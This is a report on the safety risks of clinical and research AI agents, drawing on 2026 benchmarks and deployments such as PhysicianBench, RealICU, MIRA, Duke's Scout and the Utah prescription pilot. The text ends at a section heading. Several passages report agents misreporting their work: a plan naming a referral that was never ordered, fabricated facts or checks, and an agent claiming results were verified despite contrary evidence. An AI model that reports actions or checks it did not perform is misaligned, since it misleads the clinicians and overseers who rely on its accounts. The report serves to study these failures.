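# Safety risks of AI agents that carry out multistep clinical and biomedical research tasks

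## What a clinical or research agent is and how it works

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. Hospitals use agents to search patient records and draft notes, and Utah is testing one that renews prescriptions. Biomedical researchers use them to write and run analysis code, extract data from published trials and draft papers. Most of the safety risks arise because a task can take dozens of steps, often with nobody watching each one, and some of those steps change records that a patient's treatment depends on.

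A language model on its own turns text into more text. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent builds on this. A chatbot repeats the exchange of prompt and reply, keeping the earlier conversation as context. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request to outside software, for example to search records, run a calculation or place an order. The software carries out the request, and the result is added to the text the model uses to produce its next output. An agent repeats such calls until it finishes the task or hands it to a person. Many agents run on a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts.

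### An abnormal blood result, step by step

In this invented example, a physician asks an agent to review a patient's high potassium result of 5.9 mmol/L and arrange any follow-up. The agent has the same tools as the 12 language models tested in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) on 100 tasks drawn from real consultation cases at Stanford. Eleven of those tasks were about abnormal laboratory results.

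The patient's data sits in an electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds a patient's notes, results and orders. Software reads and writes it through a standard format, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), in which every item is a separate entry of a fixed type. A laboratory value is an "Observation", a diagnosis a "Condition", a prescription a "MedicationRequest", and a referral or test order a "ServiceRequest". The Stanford agents had 14 tools. Nine search for entries, four create them (medication orders, orders for tests and referrals, appointments, messages), and one writes a file. The run might then go like this:

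1. The program around the model sends it the physician's instruction and a description of the tools. The model replies with a tool call: find this patient's potassium results for the past year.
2. The program runs the search and adds the reply to the conversation. The earlier values are normal, so the rise is new.
3. Further calls fetch the patient's kidney function and current medications. The list includes spironolactone, a drug that raises potassium.
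4. The model writes out the possible explanations: the drug, worsening kidneys, or a blood sample damaged in handling, which gives a falsely high reading. It then drafts an order for a repeat test.
5. The model writes a note for the physician and returns a closing message with no tool call in it. That ends the loop.

Liu and colleagues describe the same process mathematically. At turn $t$, the model picks a tool call $a_t$ using only the instruction and the results so far, $o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}$. It has no direct access to the record itself, whose present state is $s_t$. The call then moves the record to a new state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. A search leaves the state unchanged, but creating an order changes it.

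The tasks needed 27 tool calls on average. The program stopped a run (one attempt at one task, from instruction to final report) after 100 turns, or earlier if the model got stuck, for instance by making the same call with the same result five times in a row. It also logged every message, tool call and result. Such a log is called the run's trace.

### What reaches the model

An agent works from its instructions and the results of its own queries, so the information it has depends on how it writes those queries. In the Stanford set-up, the program truncated any query result longer than 10,000 characters and attached a notice suggesting a narrower search.

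Liu and colleagues publish one failed run in full, by the model Claude Opus 4.6. The patient is a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol, whose symptoms have worsened. The agent first searched for her diagnoses with a limit of 20 entries, and the search returned 20. A later search with a higher limit returned 47. If the agent had stopped after the first search, the model would have received fewer than half of her diagnoses.

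Finding the relevant record did not prevent an error either. The agent found a telephone note recording that her condition was secondary, meaning that her adrenal glands lacked their normal stimulus. The note attributed this to steroid eye drops and opioid use. But after 44 tool calls, the agent's plan described primary disease, a failure of the glands themselves, largely because one hormone level was high. The plan therefore recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces a hormone her glands still made and can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload.

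Sometimes the people who deploy an agent set its limits. Duke University's health system runs Scout, an agent that answers clinicians' questions about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that between May and July 2026 Duke phased out the option to search a patient's whole history and replaced it with a two-year window. Whole-history tasks had cost a median of $1.51 each, compared with $0.13 for tasks with a 30-day window. A search now misses a scan from three years ago unless a more recent note mentions it.

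Utah's prescription agent, made by the company Doctronic, has even less information. It works from what the patient types and a national record of dispensed medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full EHR could add: laboratory values, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses, allergies and recent notes. A hospital may have stopped a drug last week while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. The office encouraged EHR access but did not require it, arguing that the pilot's list of about 190 medicines already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that pharmacists and telehealth services renew prescriptions with similarly limited information. In the same memorandum, the office concedes that the main weakness of this comparison is that the pilot renews medicines for long-term illness, where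 a patient's history is most useful to a prescriber.

### Advising, preparing and acting

An agent can work with the record at three levels of autonomy, though finer scales exist. It can advise, returning text and leaving the rest to a person. It can prepare an action, such as an unsigned order, for someone to approve. Or it can act by itself, so that the order takes effect at once. In the potassium example, an agent that advises writes a note suggesting a repeat test, one that prepares actions leaves the order in the physician's queue, and one that acts by itself sends the order to the laboratory.

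The same model can fill all three roles, depending on its tools and permissions. Ngo and colleagues explain that a hospital can make a tool read-only, confine it to one patient, or hold every change to the record until a person approves it. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes current applications as mostly preparatory, in that the agent gathers information and a clinician makes the final decision.

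The agent in the Utah pilot began in the preparing role and was later meant to act alone. It checks that a valid prescription exists, questions the patient, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The agent acts alone once review happens afterwards, because doctors can then find a bad renewal but can't stop it. As of July 2026, doctors still reviewed every refill, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). By then, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had recommended suspending the program immediately, arguing that patients who keep refilling without an assessment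 may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The role matters because a wrong answer does harm only if the person reading it acts on it, and that person may notice the error, whereas a wrong action has already changed the record. Suppose an agent with prescribing rights orders fludrocortisone for the woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency. The order joins her medication list, and the pharmacy fills it. The next physician assumes a colleague chose the drug deliberately, and any other agent that queries her medications receives the order as fact. Cancelling the order later does not undo the doses she has taken or the decisions that others based on it.

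Advice can end up in the record too, if people copy it there. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an adviser, not an agent, that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used inside their record system. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). More than half of those recommendations (67) appeared in the final documentation, even though they had to pass through a human to get there. In 118 encounters, the tool also led clinicians to fully remove a risk present in their first notes.

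### The same loop in research

A research agent starts with a question rather than a patient. It drafts an analysis plan, writes and runs code, reads the output or error message, then revises the code and runs it again. Once it has a result, it writes up the methods and findings. Its tools are a programming environment, literature databases, data files and, in some laboratories, experimental equipment.

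In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) took Anthropic's Claude through five stages of such a workflow. They used a public dataset from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on the 12-year outcomes of 7,802 patients with a form of macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. An earlier team had published its results and analysis script, so Wu and colleagues could compare the agent's work with them, which isn't possible for most research questions.

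Here too, the model receives only part of the data. For a dataset with thousands of rows, it receives the column names, a few sample rows and whatever summaries its code prints. If the code drops a group of patients by mistake, the model can detect the error only if a later output happens to show that they are missing.

Just as a clinical agent can place a wrong order, a research agent can introduce a wrong result into the literature, where other researchers pool it with results from other trials and guideline panels rely on the pooled result. For this reason, *EviSearch* (2026), a system of agents that extracts data from published clinical trials, stores each value with a pointer to its source. Its developers want people to verify the output before it informs a pooled analysis or a clinical decision. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue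 that evaluation should cover the whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions, since a good model can be part of an unreliable sequence.

### Agents in use in late 2026

Scout, used at Duke, is the best documented hospital agent in routine use. In their deployment study, Yeh and colleagues counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months, involving the records of about 37,000 patients. Scout only advises, and it does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Yeh and colleagues also summarise a randomised crossover trial in seven specialties, in which clinicians finished record-review tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout, with answers that were no less accurate and somewhat more complete. A manual check of 187 of Scout's claims found none fabricated, but that result is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%, which would mean many false claims at Duke's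 volume. The deployment study did not measure patient outcomes.

The large vendors of electronic health record systems are moving from search tools toward agents that carry out tasks. Pennic (2026) reports in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* that Oracle Health launched an agent for nurses in September 2026 with voice search, summaries and bedside charting. Epic's agents, and those that hospitals build on its platform, can now carry out tasks in other companies' applications, according to Landi (2026) in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) describes Epic's plans to connect with outside agents in both directions and an unresolved dispute over which tasks outside software may perform and who controls access. These reports show what the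 products are meant to do but give no evidence of how well they work.

There is little such evidence. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) graded the evidence for 29 clinical, administrative and research agents from E0, no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, a randomised or similarly strong study showing outcomes that matter to patients. Twenty agents were graded E0 and nine E1, which covers early tests and simulations. None reached E2, a prospective study of effects in clinical work. The research agents, including Microsoft Discovery for generating hypotheses and DrugAgent for writing drug-discovery code, received no higher grades than the clinical ones. Ardic (2026) reviewed the field in November and still found mostly technical validation and proofs of concept.

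The fullest demonstration of an agent acting by itself is a simulation. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) ran their agent MIRA on more than 500 past emergency cases in a copy of a record system. The copy was not connected to any real hospital, so no order reached a patient. MIRA ordered tests, prescribed drugs and planned admissions, and it diagnosed more accurately than the physicians in the comparison. The closest thing to field data comes from Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah. In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic.

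### Four ways a run goes wrong

Errors compound because later steps build on earlier ones, and each added step can introduce another error. Some steps fail without warning. In the adrenal run, a search for the diagnosis code E27.4 returned an empty list and no error, although the record contained E27.40. A note may be outdated, mistaken or tampered with, and the model cannot examine the patient to check it. The agent's report may also not match what it did. The adrenal plan, for example, named a cardiology referral that the agent never ordered.

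## How reliably agents complete whole clinical tasks

A single success rate can hide whether an agent can ever do a task (its capability), whether it does the task every time (its reliability), and how much harm its failures would cause. For example, two agents might each succeed in half of their runs. Agent A always completes the same half of its tasks, so a hospital could assign it those and leave the rest to staff. Agent B has an even chance on every task, so nobody knows in advance which runs to trust. But agent B may still be safer if it fails by leaving out a follow-up date and agent A fails by giving wrong doses.

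Researchers separate capability from reliability by running each task several times. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single run, usually averaged over repeats. Pass^k is the share it solves in every one of $k$ runs. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the runs are independent, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}.$$

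A related figure, pass@k, is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in $k$ runs, and it comes closest to measuring capability. None of these figures measures harm, which would require judging what each error would do to a patient.

### PhysicianBench: 100 consultations, 670 checkpoints

The Stanford tasks come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the record and replies with advice. The specialist's reply gave Liu and colleagues a reference answer for each case. They selected the tasks from 185 candidates in 21 specialties, and each requires at least two steps of reasoning and more than one kind of data. A language model helped draft the task materials, and eleven physicians, most of them internists, then checked the instructions, solutions and grading.

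The tasks contain 670 checkpoints, an average of six to seven each, and an agent has to complete the whole task to get credit for it. Liu and colleagues grade the checkpoints in three ways. For an order, a program searches the record for an entry with the right drug, dose and frequency, so an agent that only writes "statin ordered" in its note fails. For a calculated value, such as a stroke risk score, a program works out the correct answer from the record, and a language model finds the agent's answer in the agent's note for comparison. For reasoning and documentation, a language model uses a written rubric to mark the work as pass, partial or fail.

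Each model attempted every task three times. These are some of the results from May 2026:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 16.7 |

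Liu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 to more thorough searching. In one task, Opus said a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed one. However, more searching isn't enough by itself, since Kimi-K2.6 made as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 but completed far fewer tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and in June it was still first on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard, with the same score. Newer models would probably do better, so these figures may understate what the best agents can do at the end of 2026.

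### Dependable on some tasks, erratic on others

If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance on every task, it would solve a given task three times in a row with probability $0.463^3 \approx 0.10$. That would be about 10 tasks out of 100, but it solved 28. Its chances must therefore differ a lot from task to task. The published averages also allow a fuller reconstruction:

| Successful runs out of three | Tasks expected at an equal 46.3% chance | Tasks for GPT-5.5 |
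|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 35 | 21 |
| 1 | 40 | 13 |
| 0 | 15 | 38 |

The right-hand column was calculated from the scores in the paper and does not appear in Liu and colleagues' tables. It shows that the model solved 62 tasks at least once. Their pass@3 is a little lower, at 57.4%, and matches an estimate of how the model would do in three new runs.

GPT-5.5 resembles agent A on about two-thirds of the tasks, where it always succeeded or always failed, and agent B on the other 34. This matters to anyone who tests an agent before relying on it, because 55 of the model's 139 successful runs were on tasks that it failed in at least one other run. Even three successes are modest evidence that an agent is reliable, since one with an 80% chance of completing a task will pass it three times in a row about half the time.

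The task types in PhysicianBench are too broad for a hospital to use them to limit an agent to the work it does well. GPT-5.5 completed 55% of the tasks that involved working up a finding or estimating a risk, and about 41% of those in prescribing and in treatment planning. Success varies much more between individual tasks than between these types, so a physician cannot tell from a task's type whether the agent is likely to complete it.

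The scores are a poor measure of harm. A 46% success rate doesn't imply that the other 54% of runs would have injured someone. Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found few outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent took broadly the right approach but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Agents also commonly named the correct action in the note but never placed the order. Opus's recommendation of an unsuitable drug for adrenal insufficiency was a more dangerous error, but it lowered the score only as much as a missing detail would.

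It is also unclear how a physician would score, because the benchmark compares models with one another. A doctor working from the same instructions might also miss items on a rubric built around one specialist's reply. Passes can be misleading too, since an agent can meet a checkpoint for the wrong reasons.

### Useful and harmful advice in intensive care

In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure harm directly. They took 94 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records, and divided each into half-hour windows. Five senior intensive care physicians labelled 930 of these windows, with at least two physicians on each. The physicians could read the whole stay, including what happened after the window. For each window, they listed the patient's acute problems, the actions likely to help within an hour, and "red flags", meaning actions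 likely to cause harm.

The agent receives only the data up to that window and recommends up to five actions. Software compares the meaning of each recommendation with the physicians' lists. The harm rate is the share of recommendations that match a red flag, averaged over patients.

The physicians used hindsight because the original doctors' actions are not a reliable standard for judging what was correct. The physicians rated 72% of the 2,196 recorded actions as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful.

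The main comparison is between two agents running on GPT-5.4. One retrieved the five earlier windows most similar to the current one. The other, ICU-Evo, kept a running memory of recent measurements, trends, critical events, periodic summaries and hypotheses about the patient. ICU-Evo recommended at least one action on the physicians' list in 67.6% of windows, compared with 48.0% for the retrieval agent, but its harm rate was also higher (0.473 compared with 0.234). Shen and colleagues explain that the agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full set of treatments for it before ruling out reasons not to. Most of the harmful advice concerned blood pressure drugs, fluids, anticoagulants, and ventilation or sedation.

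The explanation is plausible, but the figure of 0.473 is hard to believe. Shen and colleagues also break the results down by disease. In the five largest groups, which cover 82% of the patients, ICU-Evo's harm rate on GPT-5.4 ranges from 0.104 to 0.182. Even if every recommendation for the remaining patients had been harmful, the overall rate would reach only about 0.30.

A larger set of 11,862 windows doesn't show the doubling either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, labeled these windows after Shen and colleagues found that it agreed closely with the physicians. With GPT-5.4, the harm rate was 0.096 for retrieval and 0.090 for ICU-Evo, which still gave more useful advice. With two other models, the harm rate was higher for ICU-Evo than for retrieval (0.087 versus 0.073, and 0.292 versus 0.225). Shen and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of these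 differences.

The results support a weaker claim, that better memory made the advice more useful but not reliably safer. A score for usefulness alone would not have shown this. On the larger set, roughly one in ten of GPT-5.4's recommendations matched a red flag. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% of doctors' actions that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, because the two come from different labels. Judging the advice in hindsight also penalizes recommendations that were reasonable when the agent made them.

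### MIRA and the case for agents

The most favourable evidence comes from MIRA, an agent that Ferber and colleagues in Jakob Kather's Dresden group tested in a simulated emergency department. They used 574 cases from MIMIC-IV covering eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). A second language model played the patient and used the documented history to answer questions. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), MIRA could choose among more than 85,000 actions, from blood tests to surgery.

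Physicians worked through 311 of the same cases as MIRA, with the same simulated patient and options. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports diagnostic accuracy of 87.8% for MIRA and 78.1% for the physicians. It attributes the 78.1% to a panel of six, but the counts in the paper's supplement fit a group of four board-certified physicians. Compared with that group, MIRA was right and the physician wrong in 48 cases, and the reverse was true in 18, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0003$). Compared with the other group, four residents and two specialists, the counts were 64 and 14.

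MIRA also did well on some measures more directly related to patient harm. A board-certified physician checked 468 of its prescriptions and found the wrong dose in 11 and the wrong route in 15. About 4.6% of its medications were duplicates, compared with 6.8% and 0.7% for the two groups of physicians. In one case, it correctly started two overlapping anticoagulants for a pulmonary embolism but left out the instruction to stop one after five to seven days.

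Ferber and colleagues also created 80 cases to test whether MIRA could tell which patients needed a hospital bed. It admitted all 38 who did and 9 of the 42 who did not, so it erred on the side of caution. But 38 out of 38 is consistent with missing up to about 8% of patients who need a bed, and the 80 cases were variants of only 20 templates.

MIRA scored 87.8% using GPT-4o, while the much newer GPT-5.5 completed fewer than half of the Stanford tasks, but the two percentages measure different things. MIRA needed only a correct diagnosis from a set of eight common conditions, whereas a Stanford task also requires the right orders, doses and documentation. MIRA's score is an average over cases, like pass@1, so it doesn't show whether MIRA would reach the same diagnosis on a second attempt.

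In reports that *Nature* published alongside the paper by Ferber and colleagues, the reviewers praised the work but raised serious objections to the first version. Only six physicians had taken part, most of them still in training, so Ferber and colleagues recruited the board-certified group. The grading relied on GPT-4o, which also powered MIRA, and a reviewer worried that it would favour answers in its own style. Physicians then checked samples of the grading and mostly agreed with it.

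The comparison of medication lists had little to do with clinical skill. MIRA listed almost all of the patients' existing medications and the physicians listed very few, partly because emergency doctors often write "continue home medications" instead. Ferber and colleagues gave the physicians credit for such instructions in the revised version, but the gap remained wide (95% for MIRA against 12.5% for the board-certified physicians). They now present it as a difference in documentation.

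The supplement also suggests that the physicians weren't working as they normally would. By its measure of guideline adherence, the board-certified group gave appropriate antibiotics in only 5 of 23 urinary tract infections. Experienced doctors are unlikely to leave most such patients untreated, so they may not have entered every order in an unfamiliar simulation. If so, MIRA's lead on treatment is partly due to entering orders more completely. This problem affects the comparison of diagnoses less, because producing a diagnosis was the main task for both MIRA and the physicians.

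MIRA also ordered more blood tests than the physicians. One reviewer argued that an agent that is more accurate because it tests more is "just expensive". Ferber and colleagues replied that the extra tests were only cheap blood tests. Their data support this, since MIRA ordered fewer unnecessary scans than the board-certified physicians, but it also missed more of the scans that the original doctors had ordered.

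The choice of cases is a harder problem. Ferber and colleagues selected patients whose first diagnosis in the emergency department matched the diagnosis at discharge. This was reasonable, since the evidence for the disease had to be present from the start, but it excludes patients whom doctors misdiagnosed on arrival. A second opinion would be most valuable for those patients, and an overconfident agent would be most dangerous.

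### What simulated records can and cannot show

All three studies use copies of real records. These have clear advantages over invented cases because the patients have several illnesses at once, and one of MIRA's patients was taking 34 medications. Copies also let researchers measure reliability. Liu and colleagues ran the agent three times on each patient, using a fresh copy of the record each time so that every run started from the same state. A hospital could not do this with a living patient, and an ethics committee would not let an untested agent prescribe just to measure how often it fails.

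A copy's main weakness is that it doesn't respond to treatment. In RealICU, the patient's condition develops as it did under the original doctors, whatever the agent recommends. In PhysicianBench, an agent that orders a test receives confirmation of the order but no result. These studies can therefore show whether an agent makes a good decision at one moment, but not whether it would notice that a treatment was failing and change it.

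In MIRA's simulation, a request for a test that the original doctors never ordered returned "N/A". Ferber and colleagues argue that having a model invent plausible results would introduce new errors. But the available tests hint at the diagnosis, because doctors order tests that fit their suspicions. For example, a CT scan of the lung arteries in the record already suggests an embolism. The physicians in the study had the same hint, so it probably inflates everyone's accuracy more than it distorts the comparison.

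Simulated patients are also easier to interview than real ones. MIRA's patient answered from histories in discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. One reviewer called this simulated patient a "perfect historian". Ferber and colleagues audited 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis, but a history can be unusually clear and well ordered without doing so. The record may also omit some of what doctors notice at the bedside, such as how ill a person looks.

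To protect privacy, Liu and colleagues shifted laboratory values, deleted some diagnoses at random, inserted irrelevant ones and had a language model rewrite the clinical notes. Physicians checked that the cases still made sense, but the rewriting may have removed some of the contradictions and errors copied from earlier notes that make real notes hard to use.

The data come from few hospitals. MIRA and RealICU both rely on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single academic centre, and PhysicianBench relies on Stanford. MIMIC-IV is also public, and Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have encountered it in training, which would make MIRA's accuracy look better than it would be on new patients. But MIRA's results may also understate what newer models can do, because its model was already outdated when the paper appeared, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature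 studies*.

Finally, nobody in these simulations works alongside the agent. On a ward, a pharmacist might reject a wrong dose or a nurse might question an odd order, so fewer of the agent's errors would reach the patient than in the simulations. But if colleagues trust a wrong entry, it can do more damage than these benchmarks measure.

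## How an early error spreads through later steps

Error compounding is the fall in an agent's chance of completing a task successfully as the number of steps grows. A simple model assumes that every step has the same probability $p$ of success, that an error in one step does not change the odds in the next, and that any error makes the whole run fail because nothing later repairs it. Under these assumptions, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$.

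The tasks in PhysicianBench took 27 tool calls on average. If each call counts as a step, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 76% of its runs without an error ($0.99^{27} \approx 0.76$). At 97% per step, it would complete about 44%.

The assumption that every error ruins the run is the easiest to relax. Suppose the agent with a 97% success rate per step notices and repairs half of its mistakes. Only 1.5% of its steps then leave an error behind, so its effective success rate rises to 98.5% per step, and it completes 66% of its runs.

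Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around and ask how long a task can get before an agent's success rate drops below some level $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 50\%$, this gives the last column below.

| Success per step | Clean runs of 27 steps | Steps at which success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 44% | 23 |
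| 98.5% | 66% | 46 |
| 99% | 76% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so the formula can support optimism as well as pessimism. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, which looks trivial on a single-step test, lets an agent work through ten times as many steps.

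It is less clear what to count as a step. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task in PhysicianBench and did better than models that made 17. This suggests that extra calls do more than add chances to fail, because a second search can find what the first one missed. The $n$ in the formula should count only the steps that a task requires and whose errors are not corrected later, and a trace does not show which steps those are.

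### Errors that make the next error more likely

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of independence with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no medical or other outside knowledge, so a model could fail only in carrying out the steps.

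Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families ran with reasoning turned off, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on, so wrong totals carrying over from turn to turn do not explain the decline. Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes made new errors more likely.

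To separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier errors, researchers replaced a model's past answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a string of wrong sums, that may be another wrong sum.

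Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they also got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, rewards correct answers over plausible continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' remaining reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped the non-reasoning models, but telling them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

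Reasoning models could also do far more in one turn. GPT-5 summed 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps by the simple formula. These models are from 2025, and current ones are probably better.

This benefit in arithmetic may not carry over to clinical work. A model can ignore its earlier totals and add everything up again because the dictionary and every word it has received are still in the conversation. A clinical agent's earlier conclusions are harder to set aside because it chooses a drug for the diagnosis it has already reached. Even if reasoning keeps the error rate from rising after a mistake, the agent may still base its next decision on that mistake.

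There is some evidence from more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents that did household tasks in a text-based simulation, answered research questions and shopped online. In a 2026 study of failed runs, described below, agents kept and reused a wrong belief in 74 of 95 runs. That study did not test whether the wrong belief made new errors more likely, so it is stronger evidence that errors persist than that self-conditioning occurs.

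### Uneven steps and clustered failures

Steps also differ in difficulty. Fetching a potassium result is routine, while deciding why it is high may take a specialist. Suppose 26 steps of a task each succeed 99.9% of the time and one more succeeds 60% of the time. The whole run then succeeds 58% of the time. Making the 26 easy steps perfect would raise this only to 60%, but making the hard step perfect would raise it to 97%. A hospital with limited staff time would do best to have people review the hard step, if it knows which one that is.

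Averaged over the 12 models in PhysicianBench, clinical reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints and data retrieval for 12%. These shares depend partly on how many checkpoints of each kind the benchmark contains, but they are consistent with the view that the difficulty comes more from a few judgements than from the many searches around them.

Errors can also cluster in certain runs, which greatly changes how many runs are error-free. An agent that gets 97% of its steps right, as in the earlier example, completes 44% of its 27-step runs without error if its errors are independent. If it instead makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and gets 30% of its steps wrong in the tenth, its average is still 97% per step, but 90% of its runs are error-free and each bad run contains about eight errors. The average therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that often makes one small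 mistake from one that occasionally fails completely.

The second pattern seems to be common. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, mostly outside medicine. They call independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparison, and say that no evidence has confirmed it as a law. One of their examples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly connected to how full the model's context was, so a shortage of memory does not explain them.

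Chen and colleagues' other examples come from programming. In one study, traces of coding agents showed signs of trouble before the agents failed. In another, failures were concentrated after the agent had found the right part of the code. Both results are hard to reconcile with a small, constant risk at every step. Chen and colleagues do not offer a better formula and conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what makes a run go wrong.

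### Where errors enter and when they show

An error that enters near the end of a run has little time to spread. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where errors entered 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The tasks were general research questions and programming, not medicine. The language model Claude read each run's whole trace and marked the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the final failure.

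In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the fault entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The failure appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, but the longest gap was 126 steps. The gap was 5 steps for CaptainAgent, whose runs are short, and 18 for Magentic-One, in which one agent directs others that browse the web and read files.

In 42% of the 95 runs, the agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, it made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. It misread or dropped a result in ten runs (11%). These errors occurred the longest before the failure, a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for fabrications.

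One run from a different set, which Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how an error can spread without any further mistake that looks serious. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A clinical agent that sent a question about a test result to the wrong doctor could likewise keep waiting while the patient went untreated.

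The figure of 5.5 steps measures how long the system carried on after the error, because Wang and colleagues date the failure from the step at which the agent gives its wrong final output, or from the end of the run. Somebody reading the trace could often have noticed the error sooner. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was there when the error first occurred. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41 they received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on regardless. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

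An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the system changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which excludes any run where an agent caught its error and finished the task, so recovery looks rarer in their sample than it is.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how much human annotators would agree with Claude, but people had already labelled the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, which allows a partial check. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 52 runs. Where the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude chose a later step.

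### From a misread hormone level to the wrong drug

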